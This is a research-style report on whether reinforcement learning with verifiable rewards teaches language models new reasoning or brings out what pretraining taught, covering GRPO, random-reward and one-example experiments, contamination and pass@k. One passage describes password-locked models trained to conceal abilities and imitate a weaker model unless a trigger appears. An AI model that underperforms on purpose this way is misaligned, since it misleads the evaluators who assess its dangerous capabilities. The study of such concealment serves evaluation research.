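# Does reinforcement learning teach language models to reason, or bring out what pretraining already taught?

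## How models are trained on checkable answers, and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the right ones become more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RLVR as the key driver behind models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

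Most researchers accept that RLVR raises scores, but they disagree about why. The rewards may teach the model to reason in ways it could not before, or they may only make it more likely to use an ability it had already learned from the text it was first trained on. The question became pressing when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that random rewards raised one model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

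### Before any reward

A language model predicts text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Most developers don't publish that text, but the Allen Institute for AI does, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training, then another 50 to 100 billion to help the model handle long documents.

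Mid-training matters to this dispute because a model that has never received a reward may still have read a great deal of step-by-step mathematics. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and traces it, on hearsay, to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final, narrower training. This phase uses less data than pretraining, and the data are more specialised (mathematics, code, text laid out as instructions). For Olmo 3, the data included instructions and worked reasoning, which the team deliberately added to prepare the model for later stages.

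These stages produce a base model, which continues text. It often fails to answer a question in a usable format, because it has not yet learned to treat a question as a request. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses to sample requests, and preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. The result is an instruction-tuned model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, put the reward-based stage last, after both of these, and the Olmo team followed the same order for its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think.

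Researchers who want to isolate the effect of the rewards often skip the fine-tuning and apply RLVR straight to the base model. Yue and colleagues did this in all their mathematics experiments. The Olmo team released a separate family of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, for the same purpose. Other experiments start from an instruction-tuned model, and "base model" then loosely means the model as it was just before the reward-based training under study.

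### One round of RLVR

Each round of training has four steps: sample, check, reward and update. The model first writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to one problem. The rollouts differ because the model draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in most of the studies at issue, and sampled 64 rollouts per question. A checker then compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

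In the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's judgements, scores each response. RLVR needs no such model, so it takes less compute to run at scale. Its drawback is that the reward comes only at the end of the answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a false step gets full reward, while a sound solution with a slip in the last line gets none. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) links this drawback to several kinds of training failure.

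GRPO does not use the raw rewards. It first turns them into an advantage for each rollout, a number for how well that rollout did against the others written for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the problem is to add up the first 20 odd numbers. The correct answer is 400. The model writes four rollouts, and two of them are right.

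| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 400 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 420 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 361 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing each difference by it gives +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, which divides by the number of rollouts when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by one fewer would give ±0.87 instead, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

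If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each of the others would have had −0.58. If all four are right, or none, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update. So if the checker is accurate, only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes does not contribute to the GRPO update. This may help explain why the origin of the gains is hard to settle, because the model must already have produced at least one right answer, by skill or by luck, to any problem that directly drives the training.

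The update then makes tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step or a connecting word like "therefore".

A rule called clipping limits this step. It comes from an earlier algorithm, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for simulated robots and Atari games. For each token, let the ratio be its new probability divided by its probability before the update. The objective that training tries to increase contains, for each token, the smaller of two quantities:

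ratio × advantage, and (ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × advantage

Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 as a value for ε. With that value, if a token had a probability of 0.50 and its rollout has an advantage of +1, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.60. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.40. If an update has made a penalised token more likely, the full penalty still applies.

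Clipping therefore limits the incentive to move the ratio outside the band. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that the rule does not bound the ratio itself, so a token can still end up outside the band. The ratio is also exactly 1 when an update begins, so clipping has no effect until the algorithm takes a second step on the same rollouts.

### The tests, and what a score counts

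Most of the reported gains are on a handful of mathematics competitions. The most common test is MATH-500, which is drawn from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition-style problems. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH as covering seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. To get more training material, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into its training set and kept the remaining 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. Other researchers have used those 500 problems ever since.

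The AMC (American Mathematics Competitions) are multiple-choice contests for school students. The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a harder contest for students who do well on the AMC. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can easily check it. Each year's AIME has two papers of 15 questions, and with 30 questions in total, one more correct answer raises a score by more than three percentage points.

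The math tests differ widely in difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports results for five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. They scored between 47.5% and 69.4% on MATH-500, between 34.2% and 53.3% on the 2023 AMC, between 6.0% and 20.3% on AIME 2024, and between 4.0% and 10.7% on AIME 2025. Stronger models have little room left to improve on MATH. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2% on MATH, 80.6% on AIME 2024, and 78.1% on AIME 2025.

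The year of an AIME matters because a model's training data may contain the test problems or their solutions, which is called contamination. A contaminated model can recall an answer while appearing to work it out. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024. MATH had been public since 2021 and AIME 2024 took place earlier in 2024, so the training text could include problems from either. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after the models were finished, so the training text could not include its problems, except where the examiners had reused an old idea.

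Outsiders can seldom check directly whether a model's earlier training data contained the test. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading RLVR studies used models whose developers disclosed neither the pretraining nor the mid-training data, and that mid-training data containing the test could make false rewards work as well as true ones. To address this, they published everything and removed any RL-Zero training problems that overlapped with the earlier data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty rewards, warns that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful.

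A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems the model gets right in one attempt. More generally, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The two can differ widely. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

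Luck also inflates pass@k. Random guessing among the thousand possible AIME answers would find the right one at least once in 1,024 tries on about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues, who rely heavily on pass@k, acknowledge this problem. They read the reasoning behind a sample of the rarest correct answers, and they added programming tasks, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess almost never will.

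*DeepSeekMath* reported this divergence in early 2024, before there was much dispute. Training with GRPO raised the model's majority-vote accuracy (how often the most common of K sampled answers is right) but did not change its pass@K (how often at least one of them is right). The paper's interpretation was that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities. It also suggested that the set-up might be partly responsible, because training reused questions from an earlier stage and sampled answers with a basic method.

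### What "already there" can mean

In this report, elicitation means making an ability the model already has show up more reliably in its answers. Learning means acquiring an ability the base model could not show with any reasonable prompt or number of tries.

An experiment can test whether training elicited an ability or taught it. The experimenter fixes a list of prompts and a number of samples in advance, then runs the base model on a set of problems. If the base model solves a problem within those limits and its working is sound, a later gain on that problem is elicitation. If the base model fails on every attempt and the trained model then solves new problems of the same kind, the model has learned something. The problems must be new because the trained model could have memorised solutions to the old ones.

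Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model something new or elicits what it could already do depends heavily on how "could already do" is defined. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines it as the behaviours a model can practically produce with limited samples, limited further optimization and limited departure from the original model. Loosening any of these limits reclassifies some learning as elicitation. The limits have no natural values, so two teams can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model learned something new.

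A latent ability is one that the model has but its ordinary score does not show. Researchers who claim an ability was latent may have any of three quite different experiments in mind.

The easiest way to bring out what a model already knows is to change the prompt. A clearer instruction, a few worked examples or a different answer format leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any improvement must come from what the model had already learned. Base models are especially sensitive to the prompt, and Ettinger and colleagues note that fixing the prompt template has sometimes improved results more than reinforcement learning did. If the base model with a good prompt matches the RLVR-trained model, the training has taught it little beyond how to present an answer.

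Pass@k measures abilities that can show up when a model is sampled many times, even if no prompt brings them out reliably. Such an ability may have little practical use, because a right answer that appears once in 256 attempts does not help someone who cannot pick it out from the other 255. RLVR that made such an answer routine would be valuable, but it would still be elicitation.

The most contentious way to bring out an ability is a little further training. By the definitions above, an ability that appears only after further training counts as learned, however brief the training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) gives a reason to hesitate over this. It trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The abilities were present, but a tester without the password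 would not have found the prompt that revealed them. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore them in full, and it would be odd to say that those demonstrations had taught them.

Outside such a constructed case, nobody knows beforehand what is hidden. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints, versions of the same model saved at different points in its training, that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same RLVR with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%. Mao and colleagues say the checkpoints differ in reachability, which they define as the highest expected score that a fixed family of training procedures can produce from a given model within a fixed budget. They leave pass@k to future work, so it is unknown whether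 drawing many samples would have distinguished the two checkpoints before RLVR.

The 55% alone also does not show that the ability was latent, because correct rewards indicate which answers are right, and the model could have learned the task from scratch from them. Mao and colleagues therefore also train with random rewards, which give no information about which answers are right.

Suppose that training a model only on mathematics problems also improves it in other subjects. If the rewards taught it those skills, then narrow training can produce broad competence. If the skills came from the pretraining corpus, the improvement is much weaker evidence of what the rewards can do. The answer also matters for safety testing, because a developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities before the last round of training may get a reassuring score that no longer holds after a few hundred more training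 steps, which take little compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether their assessments allow for such later improvements. It gave one company 25% on that item because the company's account of how it does so was too general to check.

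## The findings: gains from random rewards and from a single example

Researchers can test how much the rewards contribute to a gain by corrupting them and training again. Shao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for mathematics. They took the training problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems with known answers from the AIME, the AMC and other sources. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each problem, and GRPO updated the model eight times on every batch of 64 problems. A run lasted 300 steps and took about a day on eight GPUs.

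Many GRPO set-ups supplement the rewards with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied predictions. Shao and colleagues used neither, so the rewards were the only deliberate influence on the model. They then tried different rewards and kept the rest of the set-up the same.

### Five rewards on the same model

The team wrote five rules for which rollouts earn a reward of 1:

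- True answers: the final answer matches the known one, as in ordinary RLVR.
- Majority vote: the final answer matches the one the model gave most often in 64 attempts before training, whether or not that answer is right.
- Format only: the rollout puts something inside the typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer. It does not matter what is in the box.
- Random: a coin flip decides, and the content of the rollout has no influence.
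- Wrong answers: the final answer matches a label that the team knows to be false. To get these labels they took the majority votes and kept only the problems on which the vote was wrong.

Training on majority-vote labels tests whether RLVR needs an answer key. The labels come from the model itself, so they add no outside knowledge, but they are right often enough to guide training. The format reward ignores correctness, but it teaches the model to put its answer in the expected format. This can raise the score by itself, because the grading program has to find an answer before it can mark it.

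The wrong-answer reward still carries some useful information. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the false labels are close to the true value, so a rollout that earns the reward may contain mostly sound working. A rollout must also reach a definite answer to match the label. This run also uses different problems from the others, presumably harder ones, since the model's most common answer to each was wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of contamination that reuses these designs, adds a harsher version that rewards every incorrect answer and no correct one.

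Only the random reward carries no information about the rollouts. In GRPO the advantages in a group always add up to zero. When a coin flip sets the rewards, every rollout has the same chance of a positive advantage, so the average advantage of each one is zero too. In the earlier example of adding up the first 20 odd numbers, the wrong answer 420 is as likely to get +1 as the right answer 400. If the model is good, most of the rewarded rollouts are right, but so are most of the penalised ones, and the two effects cancel.

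Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500. All five rewards raised that score. The table gives the gains in percentage points halfway through the run and at the end.

| Reward | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Wrong answers | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Format only | +22.0 | +13.8 |
| Random | +15.6 | +21.4 |

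Random rewards produced about 107 more correct answers out of 500, nearly three quarters of the gain from true rewards. With 500 problems, a score can vary by about two percentage points either way depending on which questions happen to be chosen, so none of these gains is a sampling accident. The February 2026 version of Shao and colleagues' paper keeps both headline gains, 21.4 and 29.1 percentage points. The breakdown by reward is from the June 2025 version.

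The order of the weaker rewards depends on when the run stops. After 150 steps the format reward was more than six points ahead of the random one, and after 300 steps it was more than seven points behind. The order also reversed between the team's first release of the results, in May 2025, and the paper. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, listed the first figures in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* as gains of 24.6 points for true answers, 21.2 for wrong ones, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Every corrupted reward gave a large gain in both releases, but differences of five or six points between them are too unstable to rely on.

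The team also varied the probability of a reward. At 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, the model gained roughly 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0 it did not change, as the GRPO formula predicts. The gain at 0.001 is the oddest result, because with 16 rollouts per problem, each problem had only about a 1.6% chance of receiving any reward. On average, about one problem in each batch of 64 contributed to the update, and its contribution was noise. The team also repeated the standard random-reward run with different random seeds and found the gain again.

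### The exam that came after the model

Shao and colleagues also tested the trained models on the AIME, averaging scores over eight attempts at each question. The results on AIME 2024 resembled those on MATH-500. True rewards added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the random and wrong-answer rewards 10.2 each.

On AIME 2025, true rewards did clearly better than the other four rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test had 30 questions with eight attempts at each, so 0.4 points is about one attempt out of 240 and 4.5 points is about eleven. The team warns that differences below about two points on the AIME may not be meaningful.

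Only AIME 2025 is newer than the model, so contamination is an obvious possible explanation for the gains on the older tests. Difficulty may also matter, because AIME 2025 is among the hardest tests in the set, and a change of habits has less room to show on a test where the model rarely succeeds. Comparing it with AIME 2024 helps separate the two explanations, since the exams have the same format and roughly the same difficulty. But that comparison involves only 60 questions, and the two years may differ in ways unrelated to what the model had read.

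### Other model families

The same five rewards gave very different results on other models. Shao and colleagues ran them on ten models in total: the two Qwen2.5-Math models, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four versions of Meta's Llama 3 and two versions of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's predecessor to Olmo 3. The table shows which rewards clearly raised the MATH-500 score for seven of the ten models. "SFT" marks a version that has been through supervised fine-tuning.

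| Model | Score before (%) | Rewards that raised it | Rewards that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | all five | none |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | all five, random more slowly | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | all but random | random |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | all but random | random |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | true, majority vote | format, random, wrong |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0 | true | the other four |
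| OLMo 2 7B SFT | 21.4 | true | the other four (format and wrong answers lowered it) |

The remaining Llama models gained little or got worse with the corrupted rewards. The most surprising result, the gain from purely random rewards, therefore appears only in the two Qwen2.5-Math models. The smaller one took more than 100 steps to improve and gained only 4.9 points on the AMC. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models do respond to the format and wrong-answer rewards, which carry some information about the rollouts.

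Llama and OLMo did not improve, so GRPO does not improve every model regardless of the rewards. Something about the Qwen models must matter, and Shao and colleagues single out their tendency toward code reasoning, in which a model works a problem by writing program code and its supposed output without running anything. But the model families differ in many other ways, including their pretraining text, later training and starting scores. The prompts also differed. Qwen2.5-Math ran with its official prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, while the other models ran with no system prompt.

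A model that starts at 3.0% on MATH-500 and scores many times higher after a few hundred training steps probably did not learn most of school mathematics in those steps. More likely, it could not at first give answers in a form the marking program would accept. Its gains are therefore hard to compare with those of a model that started at 49.4%.

Reinforcement learning also has little effect on models that have already been through it. The team trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model from the Tulu 3 project. Nearly every reward produced only minimal improvement, and for the Qwen models this included the true reward. A test with corrupted rewards is therefore most informative on models that have not yet had this kind of training.

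In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Shao and colleagues recommended that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include runs with corrupted rewards as a control. Without that control, researchers may credit their own reward for a 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math that random rewards would also have produced.

These experiments are small by the standards of the leading developers. Interconnects notes that academic RLVR projects use far less computing power than the large laboratories use for the same stage, and argues that scaling up RLVR will eventually teach models new behaviours. The random-reward result comes from runs of a few hundred steps on models of at most eight billion parameters, so we don't know from it what a much longer run would do.

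### Training on one problem

Two months earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had kept the usual rewards but cut the training set to a single problem. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and compared the results with training on 1,209 problems randomly selected from DeepScaleR.

They chose the problem by watching an ordinary run. First they trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded, for each problem, the share of rollouts that were right in every pass through the set. They then ranked the problems by the variance of that record:

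score of a problem = variance of (accuracy in pass 1, accuracy in pass 2, …, accuracy in the last pass)

A problem scores high if the model's success on it changes a lot during training, and zero if the model always or never solves it. The team picked a problem, then went back to the untrained model and trained it on that problem alone. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight rollouts per copy, for 1,024 attempts per step.

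The top-ranked problem is about wind on a sail. The pressure P is proportional to the area A of the sail and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = k × A × V³. At 8 miles per hour the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, which gives k = 1/256. The task is to find the wind speed when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds, so V³ = 2048 and V ≈ 12.70.

The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Even without reinforcement learning, the model was already likely to complete every step before the cube root. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8. So at first about one attempt in sixteen earned the reward, and those answers were less accurate than the model's usual one.

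Training on the best single problem, a geometry problem ranked 13th, raised the score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on the full set of 1,209 problems. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the one problem and to 35.9% with the full set. Training on the wind and geometry problems together gave an average of 36.6%, about the same as training on all 7,500 problems in the MATH training set (36.7%).

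The result holds for many different training problems. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems, one at a time, including some from the middle and the bottom of the ranking. Twelve of them raised the MATH-500 score by between 28.0 and 38.4 points. The subject of the problem mattered little. Each of these problems improved the model on all seven subjects in MATH, and the model scored lower on number theory after training on a number theory problem (66.1%) than after training on a precalculus problem (82.3%).

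The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the key and one that was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. Training on them still raised the score, by 18.0 and 9.0 points. Unlike Shao and colleagues, this team had kept the entropy bonus, so they removed the reward and trained with the bonus alone. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4%, a gain of 27.4 points. The same training added 6.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and 7.0 points to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's, both within the first ten steps.

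They also changed the answer key for the wind problem. With the more accurate answer, 12.7, the model reached 73.4% on MATH-500, about the same as with 12.8 (74.8%). With the wrong answer 4, which the model sometimes guesses and can learn to give, it reached 57.0%. With an enormous number that the model never guesses, it reached 64.4%, close to the result for the entropy bonus alone. So the content of the reward matters, since the model scored about ten points higher with a right or nearly right answer than with no reward, and lower than with no reward when it could learn a wrong answer.

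### How far the one-problem result can be trusted

The way Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints inflates the gains. They saved the model every 20 steps for up to 2,000 steps, tested every saved version, and reported the one with the best average on the same six tests. In some comparisons, including the one between answer keys, they took the best version for each test separately. The best of a hundred noisy scores tends to be higher than a score from a stopping point fixed in advance. This affects the full-set runs too, so the comparison between training on one problem and on 1,209 is more reliable than the size of either gain.

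The other is the starting score. The training software saves models in a more precise number format than the one Alibaba released. When the team re-saved the untrained model in that format, its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 39.6%. Control runs with neither the reward term nor the entropy bonus scored 39.8% and 39.0%. About 3.6 points of the reported 37.6-point gain therefore come from the format change rather than training. Wang and colleagues disclose this but measure their gains from 36.0%.

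The claim that training on one problem works as well as training on the full set also holds best for the model the team used to pick that problem. The table gives average scores over the six tests for several models, trained either on the wind problem alone or on all 1,209 problems.

| Model | Before (%) | One problem (%) | 1,209 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
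| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

The single problem produced 95% of the gain from the full set on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 87% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and between 58% and 65% on the other four models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from the long worked solutions of DeepSeek's R1, gained noticeably more from the larger set. Llama gained little from either. Its training was also unstable, and its scores began to fall before step 200 in almost every set-up.

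Training on a single example controls for the content of the training data. One question about wind pressure can't teach a model geometry or number theory, so the improvement across subjects must draw on something other than the facts in the training set. The design does not control for practice, since the model still makes over a thousand attempts per step and gets feedback on them. It also doesn't separate improvement in mathematics from improvement in presenting answers. The team reports that much of the gain from some of the problems, and from the full set, may come from fixing the format of the answers, although the wind problem added clearly more than that.

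### Scores that rise after the problem is solved

When trained on either the wind problem or the geometry problem alone, the model reached nearly 100% training accuracy before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. The average over the six tests rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it with the full set, where test scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps while training accuracy was still below its ceiling.

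The runs had their best averages at steps 1,540 and 2,000, so each gain compares an ordinary checkpoint with the run's best one. Choosing the best checkpoint could account for a good part of the 3.4-point gain, but it is much less likely to account for the 9.9-point gain.

The late gains depend partly on the entropy bonus. Without it, the run on the wind problem improved little after step 150. Adding the bonus raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling rollouts more randomly added another 0.8. This fits how GRPO computes its updates. Once the model solves its only problem almost every time, the reward affects training only through the rare failures, while the entropy bonus applies at every step.

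By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the wind problem it was trained on mixed the correct calculation with long strings of meaningless text in several languages. At that step it still scored 74.0% on MATH-500, and its answers to test problems read normally. The team also counted the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in the test answers. They became more frequent late in the one-problem runs and slightly rarer in the full-set run. The model already used such words before this training, and the counts do not show that the checking caught any errors.

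### Gains outside mathematics

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, with an easy part and a harder part that simple word matching cannot solve. The scores are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the training problems were all math problems.

| Training set | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
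| None | 48.0 | 30.2 |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 51.6 | 32.8 |
| DeepScaleR, 1,209 problems | 42.2 | 29.9 |
| Wind problem | 52.0 | 32.2 |
| Geometry problem | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| Both problems | 52.1 | 32.4 |

The geometry problem raised the score on the easy questions by 7.8 points, while the 1,209 problems that included it lowered the score by 5.8. The team interprets this as better generalization from one problem than from the full set. That interpretation depends on the poor result for the 1,209 problems. The MATH training set, which is six times larger, did almost exactly as well as the wind problem.

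Checkpoint selection is less of a worry here because the team chose checkpoints by their mathematics scores, not their ARC scores. The easy part has about 2,380 test questions, so a 7.8-point difference is well beyond sampling error. The harder part has about 1,170, and a 3.2-point gain there is less than two standard errors. Most questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and 30.2% is not far above that.

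The bigger gap is that the experiment had no control trained on one problem with random rewards, or with the entropy bonus alone, and then tested on ARC. Before reinforcement learning, the base model scored 48.0% on easy school science, and it may well have lost marks for how it answered. Any training that made it finish its answers in the expected form could have raised the score. The result shows that training on a mathematics problem can be followed by better science scores, but not how much of the improvement is reasoning that carried over.

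### The same problem on other models

Shao and colleagues reran the one-problem experiment on all ten of their models. They used the same wind problem but left out the entropy bonus, to match the rest of their experiments. Yiping Wang, the first author of the one-problem paper, is also a coauthor of Shao's paper.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the wind problem alone added 26.0 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for training with true rewards on the full DeepScaleR set. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved strongly, but with few exceptions the Llama and OLMo models did not. Corrupted rewards produced the same pattern of gains on Qwen and little elsewhere. The team saw it a third time with a method that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote on the test questions.

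The failures on Llama and OLMo are weaker evidence than the successes on Qwen. The variance ranking that picked the wind problem came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and a different model might need a different problem, as Wang and colleagues had pointed out. Shao and colleagues accept this but found that searching for a new problem for each model would take too many resources. Dropping the entropy bonus can also matter a great deal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rerun reached 54.8% on MATH-500, whereas the original team's published model scored 71.2%. If a change of set-up can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, the set-up may also partly explain a flat result on another family.

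## Four explanations and what each predicts

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics and a single problem contains very little, yet training with either raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores by 20 points or more. One explanation is that training brings out abilities from pretraining. Another is that the gains come from recalled answers or measurement errors. Some researchers argue that training with true rewards builds new skills, whatever random rewards do. The most recent explanation is that the outcome depends on how close the task is to what the model could already do.

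### Training surfaces what pretraining taught

Shao and colleagues hypothesise that RLVR triggers reasoning abilities the base model already has rather than teaching new ones, at least with the computing power that open research projects use. On this account, pretraining gives a model several ways to approach a problem, but the base model chooses among them badly. Training makes it use one of them more consistently, and the score rises if that one works well. In Qwen2.5-Math that approach is code reasoning, whose share of answers rose from 65% to over 90% with corrupted rewards. Llama and OLMo models had no equally useful approach for random rewards to strengthen.

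Researchers also disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which they think favours behaviour the model is already likely to produce. Chen and colleagues instead point to the model's accuracy. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so random training does it less damage. The surfacing explanation could be true with either mechanism.

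Yue and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from training with true rewards. In their view, the base model can solve whatever the trained model solves if it gets enough attempts, and training only makes success on the first attempt more likely. There is some reason to expect this, because GRPO relies on the model's own rollouts. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's written solutions and so sees steps it would not have produced. They limit their claim to current RLVR, and suggest that better exploration, larger scale or many-turn interaction with an environment might let training go beyond what the base model can solve.

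Wang and colleagues say their one-problem result supports the view that base models already reason well. The model could nearly solve the wind problem before training, so it had little mathematics left to learn from that problem. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, uses the name "Elicitation Theory" for the general idea that post-training extracts useful behaviour from the pretrained model.

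### The argument from information

Behind the surfacing explanation is an argument about what the rewards can tell the model:

1. A coin flip is independent of whether an answer is right, so random rewards carry no information about correctness.
2. The model's score on test problems rose anyway.
3. The improvement must therefore have come from what the model already knew.

Shao and colleagues draw this conclusion when they write that RLVR "must somehow be surfacing" representations learned in pretraining.

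Mao and colleagues prove the first step. Imagine two training runs with identical random draws, one with an accurate answer checker attached and one with a faulty checker. With random rewards, no training step consults the checker, so the two runs produce exactly the same model. In the notation of information theory,

I(reward; correctness | question, training history) = 0

which means that knowing the reward does not help anyone guess whether the answer was right.

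The single-problem case is weaker because its reward does carry some information. In the wind problem, the untrained model gave the rewarded answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of its attempts, so learning which answer is rewarded provides log₂(1/0.063), or about 4 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Sampling the problem a million times adds no more, because the same answer key determines every reward. The trained model solved over 170 more MATH-500 problems than the untrained one, even after allowing for the change of number format. If the untrained model had been as unlikely to give each of those answers as it was to give 12.8, specifying them all would have taken almost 700 bits.

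The weak point is the third step, which assumes that a model can only learn by receiving information. Mao and colleagues point out that when a problem has exactly one right answer, the question already determines it:

H(answer | question) = 0

H is the remaining uncertainty. The first 20 odd numbers add up to 400 whether or not anyone has done the sum. A model that answers 420 has all the information it needs but gets the calculation wrong. Training could make the calculation more reliable without supplying any information about the answer.

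Mao and colleagues describe this with a measure called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a limited class of predictors can use. Computation can increase this usable information, although it cannot increase ordinary information about an answer. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people cannot name them at a glance. Someone who learns to factor numbers quickly gains an ability, even though the number already determined the factors.

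By the same measure, the answer key in ordinary RLVR adds no information either, because each question already determines its answer. People still learn mathematics by practising on such questions, so the absence of information in the rewards does not show that the model learned nothing.

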